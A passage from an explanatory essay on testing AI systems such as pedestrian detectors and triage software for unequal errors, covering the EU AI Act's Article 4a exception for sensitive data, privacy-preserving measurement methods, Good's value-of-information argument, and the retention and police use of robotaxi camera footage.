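About 680 children and 680 adults would therefore be enough, while a large fleet may pass millions of people. Detecting a gap as wide as the one Li and colleagues found would take about 80 people per group. Detecting a gap of one point, 90% against 89%, would take about 14,700 per group, and a company that had to label 29,400 people to find it might reasonably decide to improve its detector for everyone instead.

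The 680 have to be different people, since ten pictures of the same child give much less information than pictures of ten children. The total also grows with the number of groups, and comparing all eight combinations of child or adult, male or female, and lighter or darker skin would take about 5,440 people.

Unequal errors are hardest to find in rare groups. If 1 in 200 pedestrians used a wheelchair, a carmaker would have to film about 136,000 people to find 680 wheelchair users by chance. Inviting 680 wheelchair users would intrude on far fewer people, but those who volunteer may differ from those who decline. Similarly, the patients who refuse to tell a hospital their ethnicity may be the ones it has treated worst.

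### What European law permits

European data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing sensitive facts known as special categories. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation among them, but not age or sex. A company can therefore follow the ordinary rules when it checks whether its software misses children, but it needs one of the narrow exceptions to check whether the software misses Black people or wheelchair users, even if it wants to protect them.

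The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such an exception. Article 10(5) let the providers (developers) of high-risk systems, such as software that triages emergency patients, process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover deployers, such as a hospital that uses the software.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A new Article 4a would cover providers and deployers of all AI systems. It would also weaken the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for the rest.

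The EU's data protection authorities responded in January with the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a wider exception in principle, because undetected bias may harm more people than the testing does. But they asked lawmakers to restore the strict necessity requirement, to limit the exception for lower-risk systems to serious cases, and to give examples.

Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says the changes came into force on 27 July. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaces Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which keeps the wider scope but requires the processing to be strictly necessary, whoever does it. Deployers, and providers of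 lower-risk systems, can use the exception only for bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. The preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits and licences.

Anyone relying on Article 4a must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, and record why they needed it. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deletion limits what a thief or a future government could get, but a hospital that updates its triage software a year later may have to ask patients for their ethnicity again.

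The exception does not apply to pedestrian detection in cars. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems in products that have their own safety legislation, such as cars, and Article 4a is not one of them. A carmaker that wanted to label pedestrians by ethnicity or disability would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent, which is hard to get from passers-by.

### Ways to test with less exposure

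The simplest way to get consent is to recruit people and pay them. In November 2025 Sony AI released FHIBE, which AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) calls the first public, globally diverse, consent-based set of human images for testing bias. Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) says it contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. The participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, earned at least their country's minimum wage, and can withdraw later. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $156 per person, plus around $450,000 in fixed costs. At that rate per person, collecting images of the 1,360 people in the example would cost about $212,000 before fixed costs, which a carmaker could easily afford.

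However, FHIBE cannot be used to check for the two gaps that matter most on the road, in detecting children and in detecting wheelchair users. It includes no children because participants had to be adults. To protect participants, Sony publishes disability data only as totals, so outsiders cannot compare how well a detector finds wheelchair users and other people. Residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part, presumably because of those states' privacy laws. The photographs are also sharp and mostly well framed, unlike a car's view of a pedestrian in the rain.

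Consent doesn't remove the risk either. Anyone who registers and accepts the terms can download the pictures, and Sony warned participants that someone might use their pictures for deepfakes. If a participant withdraws, Sony removes their pictures and tells users to delete the old version, but it can't undo software that others have already built with those pictures.

A carmaker could make its tests more realistic by paying families and wheelchair users to cross a closed track in front of its cars. It would need the parents' consent for the children, and people may behave differently on a track than on a street. No real person appears in a finished computer-generated image. *WheelPose* uses such images to improve software that estimates wheelchair users' posture, but a generator can only produce movements its designers thought of, so it might never show a wheelchair user going backwards.

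Another option is to use a trusted third party. A hospital that wants to know whether its triage software underestimates urgency more often for one ethnic group could send coded patient numbers and the software's errors to a statistics office that already holds people's ethnicity. The office would match the records and return only an error rate for each group. The hospital would never learn any patient's ethnicity, but the office would learn who had been to hospital, and the combined file would be a new target for thieves. If the hospital had collected the ethnicity data itself under Article 4a, the ban on access by other parties would be an obstacle to sending it to the office.

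With cryptography, no single office has to know who belongs to which group. In a simple version, a patient's phone records the answer "yes, I belong to this group" as a 1 and splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to 1,001, such as 370 and 631. It records a "no" as a 0 and splits it into two numbers that add up to 1,000, such as 582 and 418. The hospital stores one number and a charity stores the other, and neither can learn anything from its number alone.

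To count how many of 500 misjudged patients belong to the group, the hospital and the charity each add up their own numbers for those patients and combine only the two sums. The last three digits of the result are the answer. The secrecy fails if the hospital and the charity share their lists. The secrecy also makes it harder to find the cause of an error. Li and colleagues had the images and the labels side by side, so they could see that the detectors missed small figures.

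A published total can reveal what happened to an individual. If a hospital reports that its software misjudged one of its two wheelchair users, each of them can work out whether the other was misjudged. Differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting such leaks, adds a random number to each published count. This limits how much a change in one person's result can affect the probability of publishing any particular count, and a setting called epsilon determines the limit. At an epsilon of 0.5, such a change can make a count at most 1.65 times as likely, and the random number shifts each count by about 2 on average.

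In the example, the detector misses 68 of 680 adults and 102 of 680 children. Noise might change the reported counts to 66 and 104, which barely affects the gap. But if the detector misses 2 of 20 wheelchair users, a shift of 2 changes the reported miss rate from 10% to 0% or 20%. Noise therefore works badly for small groups, which also need the protection most.

The last method is to guess the missing information. American lenders generally may not ask about race when people apply for most kinds of credit, so analysts estimate it from applicants' surnames and addresses. Applicants don't have to disclose their race, but the analyst creates a record of each person's probable race without their knowledge.

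Wrong guesses about which group people belong to also distort the result. If the two groups are the same size and each guess is right 80% of the time, regardless of the person's outcome, the measured gap is only 60% of the real one, by the same formula used for the gap that remains after deletion. A five-point gap then appears as three points, and detecting it takes about 1,900 people per group instead of 680.

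Guessing people's groups can also exaggerate a gap. The invented lender that approved everyone in district 1 and nobody else had a real gap of 60 points between the groups. An analyst who guessed each applicant's group from their district would find a gap of 100 points. The method does not work for pedestrians, because a car does not know their names or addresses. Surnames also reveal little about disability.

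### The case against collecting

Some people distrust this kind of collection even when its purpose is fairness, partly because the labels may be wrong. Li and colleagues' annotators agreed closely, but this only shows that they judged the same images similarly. They had two labels for sex and could not ask the people pictured. Random errors usually make a gap look smaller, so they are unlikely to have produced one of 20 points. It would be more damaging if the annotators mistook some short adults for children. Short people are harder to detect, so this would exaggerate the gap, and a researcher would need people's real ages to check for it.

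Surveillance is a more serious worry. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* warns that people who disclose a disability risk discrimination in healthcare and employment, and that unusual patterns in their data make them easier to re-identify. The person who travels backwards in a wheelchair is the pedestrian whom software is most likely to misjudge, and is also the easiest to recognise in a set of images. People may also break promises about how the data will be used later, as the Medicaid enrollees found when immigration authorities received their addresses.

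The best reply is to keep as little data as possible and delete it as soon as possible. An auditor who labels 1,360 pedestrians without names, counts the misses and deletes the labels has no list of disabled people to hand over. Someone recognisable from the footage is fully protected only if the auditor deletes that too, but then nobody can check the work. Consent matters most for these people.

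Critics can also say that measurement changes nothing. Researchers reported in 2019 that detectors did worse on children, and Li and colleagues found the same thing years later. Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to look for bias in lower-risk systems. If a company studies disabled people and then does nothing, those people have taken a risk for no benefit.

But people have used such data to correct unfair treatment, as American transplant programmes did when they restored Black patients' lost waiting time. The critics' complaint is better directed at tests with no commitment to act on the results. Alamoudi and colleagues suggested a limit on how far a triage tool's accuracy may differ between groups, and a regulator could set a similar limit for cars. For example, if a carmaker's software missed children at a rate more than five percentage points above its rate for adults, the regulator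 could require its cars to drive more slowly near schools until the company had closed the gap.

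## Should AI systems be kept from perceiving more than they need?

An auditor who deletes the labels after a fairness test still had to collect them. A stricter safeguard would keep a system from perceiving certain facts at all, for example by leaving age estimation out of a car's software. A formal argument from decision theory against such limits is that a rational chooser can always ignore a fact that turns out not to matter.

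### Why free information never hurts a rational chooser

The British statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it further back, to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers the chooser's expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

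Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, illustrates the proof with someone who must decide today whether to pack an umbrella for a mountain walk tomorrow. The chance of rain is 20%, and the walker values the outcomes like this:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Pack the umbrella | 3 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 0 |

Packing the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so a walker who knows nothing more leaves it at home and gets 0. Suppose the walker can check a barometer. If it has fallen, the chance of rain is 95%, and packing the umbrella is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8. If it has not fallen, the chance is 15% and packing is worth −0.4, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home. The barometer must fall on one day in 16 for the overall chance of rain to be 20%. Checking it is therefore worth 2.8 ÷ 16, or about 0.18, on average.

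The general result has the same form:

average over readings of (value of the best act given that reading) ≥ value of the best single act, averaged over readings

Reading the barometer can't lower the expected value of the walker's choice, because the walker can still do whatever they would have done without it. If no reading would change the choice, the expected value stays the same. Good applied the argument to facts the chooser already has, since looking something up in one's own records is also an observation. On this view, a hospital with patients' race on file has no more reason to ignore it than the walker has to ignore the barometer.

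### What the proof leaves out

Good assumed that the observation is free, but the calculation includes only the chooser's own losses. Suppose the only barometer hangs in a neighbour's living room, and the walker reads it through the window. The walker gains 0.18, while the neighbour may lose much more. A company could include strangers' losses in its own utilities, but then the information would no longer be free, and the proof wouldn't settle whether to collect it.

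Schurz stresses that the proof works for any utilities. But when the utilities are wrong, better information helps a system pursue the wrong goal. In the earlier example, a car had to pass close to either a middle-aged adult or an 80-year-old woman. If it can't detect their ages and picks a path at random, the expected number of deaths is 0.035. If it can detect their ages and minimises lost years of life, it always takes the woman's path, and expected deaths rise to 0.05. Anyone who thinks the car should save as many lives as possible would prefer that it couldn't detect their ages.

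The proof also assumes that knowing something changes nothing else. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would enjoy the novel less after learning who the villain is. In another case, someone predicts whether the chooser will look out of the window before choosing, and puts money in one of two boxes accordingly. The chooser does better by not looking. Many shops don't tell cashiers the combination of the safe, because a robber could force a cashier who knew it to open the safe. Similarly, a court can make a company hand over video only if the company still has it.

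Good's chooser makes one decision, after which the barometer no longer matters, but video of a street stays useful to other people with other aims. Suppose a woman visits a clinic every week, and a robotaxi happens to film her there on 10% of her visits. If the company deletes its video after a week, there is a 10% chance at any time that it holds footage of her there. If it keeps video for a year, the chance is more than 99%.

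### Ignorance as a form of fairness

Some people who favour limits appeal to equal respect rather than privacy. They argue that a system respects everyone equally if it takes no notice of who they are, in the spirit of Lin's view that a right not to be killed does not weaken with age. But respect often requires noticing differences. A car that gives a man with a walking frame the same six seconds to cross as a runner treats him badly. German law reflects both points, since it bars crash software from weighing lives by personal characteristics and also obliges drivers to take special care around children and old people. Equal respect is a good reason not to rank lives, but it is not a reason to keep a car from noticing that someone walks slowly.

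The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both proposed judging rules by whether people would choose them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi's choosers assume they are equally likely to be anyone, so they prefer the rules with the best average outcome. Rawls's choosers compare rules by how the worst-off person fares.

This argument allows machines to use facts about people, because those behind the veil are choosing a rule, and the rule can depend on such facts. In the simulated crossings of Pu and colleagues, for example, adjusting the braking distance to the pedestrian's age cut the average rate of near misses across the three age groups from 12.8% to 6.1%, which would persuade Harsanyi's choosers. It also cut the rate for seniors, the worst-off group, from 18% to 8%, which would persuade Rawls's.

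Both might prefer a wide margin for everybody, if they could accept slower journeys. They would also care about what the car does with its data afterwards. Someone who might turn out to be a woman hiding from a violent husband would want the car to estimate her age if that helped it to brake, and then to delete any record of her.

In 2016, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel wrote about "deliberate ignorance", the conscious choice not to seek or use information. One purpose they discuss is impartiality. For example, an examiner who marks scripts without names can't favour a pupil, even unconsciously. Trying to disregard a known fact works less well, and this seems true of some software too. When Young and Matthews instructed language models to ignore patients' sex, the models still rated otherwise identical men and women differently.

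Schurz objects that ignorance can make decisions less fair as well as less accurate, and gives the example of a factory that needs someone physically strong. Suppose the factory compares 100 pairs of applicants, each a man and a woman, and the man is stronger in 70 pairs. A manager who always picks the man passes over the stronger applicant 30 times, while one who hides the applicants' sex and tosses a coin does so about 50 times. Schurz measures unfairness by the number of pairs in which the less able candidate wins, and by that measure the coin toss is less fair.

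However, the total doesn't reflect who is wronged. The manager who goes by sex wrongs 30 women and no men, and every strong woman is certain to lose. The coin toss wrongs about 15 women and 35 men, but it gives every strong applicant a chance. Many people would think the coin toss fairer, even though it wrongs more people. Schurz's own solution, testing the applicants' strength, is better than either, because once the factory knows how strong someone is, their sex adds nothing to the prediction.

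### Watching movement instead of age

In November 2019 a group of British academics, officials and people from industry applied similar reasoning to cars when they discussed whether cars should detect and use protected characteristics. According to *Autonomous vehicles and safety*, from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, they thought it better to rely on general safety mechanisms and accurate prediction of where people will move. They judged the technology too crude to make decisions based on protected characteristics, and wanted cars to make everyone safer instead of targeting particular people. They also doubted that anyone could dictate what developers put into the software, and preferred to specify results, such as giving all pedestrians time to get out of the road after crossing.

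A pedestrian's movement is more useful to a car than their age, because age affects the risk of a collision mainly through what the person does next. Speed and direction also reveal little about someone, so relying on them protects privacy. But measuring the relevant trait directly doesn't always protect privacy. A factory that tests applicants' strength might discover that one has a muscle disease, which it wouldn't learn by asking their sex and using that to estimate strength.

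Movement cannot replace age completely, though. A boy and a woman standing still at the kerb have the same trajectory so far, but the boy is more likely to dash out. A car could look for finer clues, such as which way each is facing or whether a ball has just rolled into the road, but in some cases age would still improve its prediction. The group agreed that people should revisit the question as companies put cars on the road without safety drivers. Waymo and others have since deployed such cars, and software that estimates pedestrians' ages has improved.

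### Wrong labels and false ones

Mistakes alone are a poor reason to stop software from sorting people, though some people consider them sufficient. A barometer is worth checking before a walk even if the day stays dry one time in 20 when it falls. It matters more whether a label with a given error rate would ever change the best choice.

Suppose that leaving a child only the short margin meant for adults is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a car for an adult. The car should leave the wide margin whenever the chance that the pedestrian is a child is above about 1%. If 5% of the people the software labels as adults are really children, the car should leave everyone the wide margin. By Good's reasoning, a label that never changes the choice has no value, so even a tiny loss of privacy is reason enough to leave it out. If the error fell to 0.5%, the label would become useful, because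 the car could pass people labeled as adults more quickly.

This reasoning assumes that designers know the error rate. They may know it for the whole population but not for girls at night or very tall children, and the system can then be confidently wrong about the same people repeatedly.

People may also pretend to belong to a favoured category. If cars gave more room to anyone whose phone reported a wheelchair, some people without one would report one too. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair and another 1 in 100 falsely reports one. Two out of three reports would then be false. Designers could require proof, but a register of wheelchair users or a doctor's certificate on every phone would involve much more sensitive data.

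Faking a category does little harm if it only earns the faker extra caution. If a healthy 25-year-old fools a car into slowing down, its passengers lose a few seconds. Faking does much more harm when protecting one person puts another at risk, as with Liu's imaginary "immunity device", which would steer an out-of-control car towards someone else. The risk of faking is therefore a good reason to keep categories out of crash decisions, but a weak reason to keep them out of ordinary driving.

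### What blindness does to children and disabled people

Disabled people and parents have reason to distrust machines that ignore differences between people. Pedestrian detectors have missed children more often than adults, and driving software can misjudge someone who uses a wheelchair in an unusual way. A car that stops and waits for a pedestrian to look at it may wait a long time if the pedestrian is blind. American states require drivers to take particular care around people with white canes, and a car can't obey these laws without recognising a cane.

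A car that ignores differences between people can go wrong in several ways, and each takes different information to fix. If it fails to see children, its engineers need labelled pictures of children during development, but the finished detector only has to report a person. If it misjudges how a wheelchair moves, it has to recognise wheelchairs, a broad category that anyone in the street can see. If it leaves too little room, its designers can often leave more room for everyone. The margin that Pu and colleagues gave children is 3.74 metres longer than the one for adults, which a car at 30 km/h covers in less than half a second. In busy streets many such delays would add up, and a company that competes on journey times would notice them.

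The reply therefore justifies a car in perceiving size, mobility aids and canes while a person is near the road, but not in estimating someone's exact age, recognising the same boy tomorrow or keeping his picture. The reply is much stronger in a hospital with ten ventilators for twenty patients, where staff must choose who gets one and leaving out a relevant fact about a patient can lead to deaths.

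### What happens to robotaxi footage

The possibility that data will be reused for other purposes is a separate argument for limiting what AI systems perceive, because it applies even when a system needs the data and interprets them correctly. The best objection is that some of these secondary uses are good, so regulating uses would be wiser than limiting perception. Robotaxis are a test case, because they film everyone around them to avoid hitting them, and the footage is also valuable for purposes unrelated to driving.

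Waymo says on its website that its cars have as many as 29 cameras, according to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, published by Michigan Public. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Krontiris, Grammenou and colleagues, 2020) notes that self-driving cars record the faces of pedestrians and cyclists and the number plates of other vehicles, and cites estimates of 1.4 to 19 terabytes of sensor data an hour. The car processes most of this data itself, but companies may take some of it to train their software.

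Police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had served search warrants for Waymo footage by 2023, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. In 2025 the Los Angeles police posted a Waymo clip of a hit-and-run on YouTube, still marked "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information," and asked the public to help identify the driver. Few people would object to catching a driver who left an injured pedestrian in the road.

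The same cameras film protests. During the 2025 demonstrations in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people vandalised Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that police would use the video. Michigan Public found no evidence that they did. Gizmodo reported in *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* that police have used the company's footage in protest investigations, always with a warrant or subpoena. The two accounts may concern different protests, but whichever is right, demonstrators had the same fear because they could not tell what footage the cars would keep.

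Waymo says it considers police requests for footage only when they come through a formal legal process. In November 2026 its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana gave search warrants and court orders as examples, and said that the company reviews the scope of each request (EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026)). A day earlier, The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) had described police records from the Phoenix area in which officers repeatedly asked for video of hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars and never received it. Most of the cases remained unsolved, but many hit-and-runs go unsolved anyway, so the missing video may not be the main reason. Still, a victim might fairly ask why officers didn't get a warrant, or why the company didn't tell them they needed one.

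A warrant requirement only restricts what the police can demand. In July 2026 Waymo itself called the police in San Mateo, California, about two 15-year-old passengers who had allegedly been drinking and firing toy guns from the car window. According to the police, Waymo's systems had detected their behaviour, and the company then disabled the car. Officers released the teenagers to their parents, and any charges depended on what the video from inside the car showed.

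In an interview with Michigan Public, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares such monitoring to a taxi driver's glances in the rear-view mirror, and thinks a company may reasonably want to know who slashed its seats. The comparison fits recording less well than watching, because a driver can't replay what the mirror showed. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT accepts that carriers have duties to report, but worries that companies will use those duties as a pretext for hoarding identifiable data. He also doubts that companies have to monitor passengers at all.

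When the European Data Protection Board was drafting its guidelines on connected vehicles, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association said that manufacturers cannot identify pedestrians recorded by outward-facing cameras, and that manufacturers' legal duties should begin only when data leave the vehicle (Just Auto). The first claim is true in the sense that a carmaker has no list matching faces to names. But European law also considers whether someone else could reasonably identify the person, and the Los Angeles police published their clip so that someone else would. Blurring faces strengthens the claim that pedestrians cannot be identified, although a neighbour might still recognise a man with a blurred face as he leaves his front door.

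According to Krontiris and colleagues, Germany's Bavarian data protection authority considered that a dash cam could be lawful if technical safeguards ensure that it makes only short recordings connected with an accident. Its counterpart in Baden-Württemberg rejected continuous recording without a clearly defined purpose. Regulators also want companies to inform the people they film, for example with a sticker on the vehicle, but a sticker gives pedestrians no way to avoid the camera. The Bavarian authority suggested that a research exemption might cover cameras used to develop self-driving cars, but there was no European consensus on this in 2020.

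Surveys offer only limited guidance. In a Pew Research Center poll from July 2026, 71% of Americans said they would feel uncomfortable in a driverless car and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. Only 5% had ever ridden in one. The poll asked about riding, which people may dislike for reasons unrelated to privacy. Krontiris and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Bloom and others in which participants felt overwhelming discomfort at the idea that cars could track and identify people. Waymo launched its service in Phoenix a year later, so the participants were judging something they had hardly seen. Their discomfort is consistent with Bigman and Gray's finding that about nine in ten people preferred cars that ignore age, gender and status. The public seems to object more to identification than to detection, but this evidence is too weak to justify a particular retention period.

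### Five places to set a limit

A company or regulator can protect people's privacy at any stage, from capturing data in the street to storing it. Acting earlier gives stronger protection but usually reduces safety more.

The firmest limit is the choice of sensor, because nobody can misuse an image that was never recorded. Radar and laser scanners do not record skin colour or the writing on a protester's placard, at least not as a camera does. An outsider can check this limit by inspecting the car or taking it apart. But a car with no cameras could not tell a red traffic light from a green one. Using cameras too coarse to capture faces wouldn't work either, because a camera that can detect a distant child will also record the faces of people nearby. Suppose software needs a child 1.2 metres tall to span at least 50 pixels, the minimum size that Li and colleagues used, at a distance of 80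 metres. Each pixel then covers 2.4 centimetres at that distance but only 1.2 millimetres at 4 metres, where a face 15 centimetres wide spans 125 pixels.

Limiting sensors works better when the task is simpler. Inside the cabin, a car can use a switch in the belt buckle and a weight sensor in the seat to check whether its passengers are ready to leave. These sensors would not have detected the toy guns in San Mateo or shown who had damaged the seats, so a robotaxi company that relied only on them would have to accept more repairs and perhaps some danger to the public.

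A car with cameras can process the pictures on board and delete them at once, keeping only a note such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left" for a few seconds and sending nothing away. Police then can't obtain the pictures, nobody can leak them, and the company can't later use them for another purpose. Deleting them reduces safety only a little at the time but a good deal later, because engineers couldn't study the child their software missed, auditors couldn't measure unequal errors, and investigators of a crash like the one in Santa Monica would have less evidence. A sensible compromise is for the car to overwrite its video every 30 seconds and save it only after a collision or sudden braking, much as the Bavarian authority had in mind for dash cams. Paid volunteers could supply much of the training data instead.

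Outsiders would find this harder to check than the absence of a camera. They could compare how much data a car records with how much it transmits. A car that records 1.4 terabytes an hour for ten hours and uploads 10 gigabytes has sent less than a thousandth of its data, so it can't be sending all its video. But 10 gigabytes is enough for 100,000 small pictures of faces. A convincing check would also need access to the software and proof that the cars on the road run the same version.

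Coarse categories limit what the software concludes from a picture. A car could sort people into pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users and record nothing finer, just as European awareness messages give height in only three classes. This stops anyone from ranking a 34-year-old above a 36-year-old, and makes people harder to single out from a log. The car may be less safe if it cannot allow for an old man's slow walk, although it can measure his speed directly. Outsiders can test whether the software keeps to these categories by showing it staged scenes and reading its output, but that wouldn't reveal what it infers internally. Coarse labels also offer no protection if the company keeps the pictures.

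A narrower rule bars a system from using a fact in one decision but allows it in others. Germany's ban on weighing lives in a crash is an example. Such a rule doesn't reduce safety if the excluded fact is irrelevant to the decision. But the system still has the information, so the rule does nothing to prevent tracking or police requests. Software can also use proxies for the excluded fact.

To check such a rule, a tester could run pairs of simulated emergencies that differ only in whether a figure looks 30 or 75, and count how often the car chooses a different path. The figures in each pair must move identically, or the tester could mistake a response to speed for a response to age. If the car's paths never differ in 300 independent pairs, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The company would have to lend its software or run the test under supervision.

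Rules on access and retention are the weakest limit, because the data still exists and the holder has to follow them. They also reduce safety the least, since deleting old video doesn't affect how well a car brakes. Retention rules are stronger than access rules, because a warrant can override a company's access policy but can't bring back deleted video, as San Francisco police found in 2026. According to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026), a man stole clothes from a yoga studio and escaped in a Waymo. By the time police served a warrant in April, the company had deleted the cabin video, and the exterior cameras had blurred people's faces. The account that booked the ride didn't lead to him either. In an earlier theft in Los Angeles, police stopped the robotaxi and arrested the passenger without needing any stored video.

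A company could delete its video on a schedule and still preserve evidence for some investigations. If police ask within a few days, it could set aside ten minutes of video from one street and release it only if a judge approves. It would delete the rest as usual, and victims of a hit-and-run would depend less on how quickly an officer can get a warrant.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Waymo doesn't publish how long it keeps video. Its sister company Google reports that governments worldwide made nearly 290,000 requests for user information in the first half of 2025, and that it disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Michigan Public describes this as a total for all of Google's platforms, including Waymo. A separate count for robotaxis would show how often police obtain street footage. An independent auditor could also compare that count with a log of every time anyone,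 including company staff, opened a stored video.
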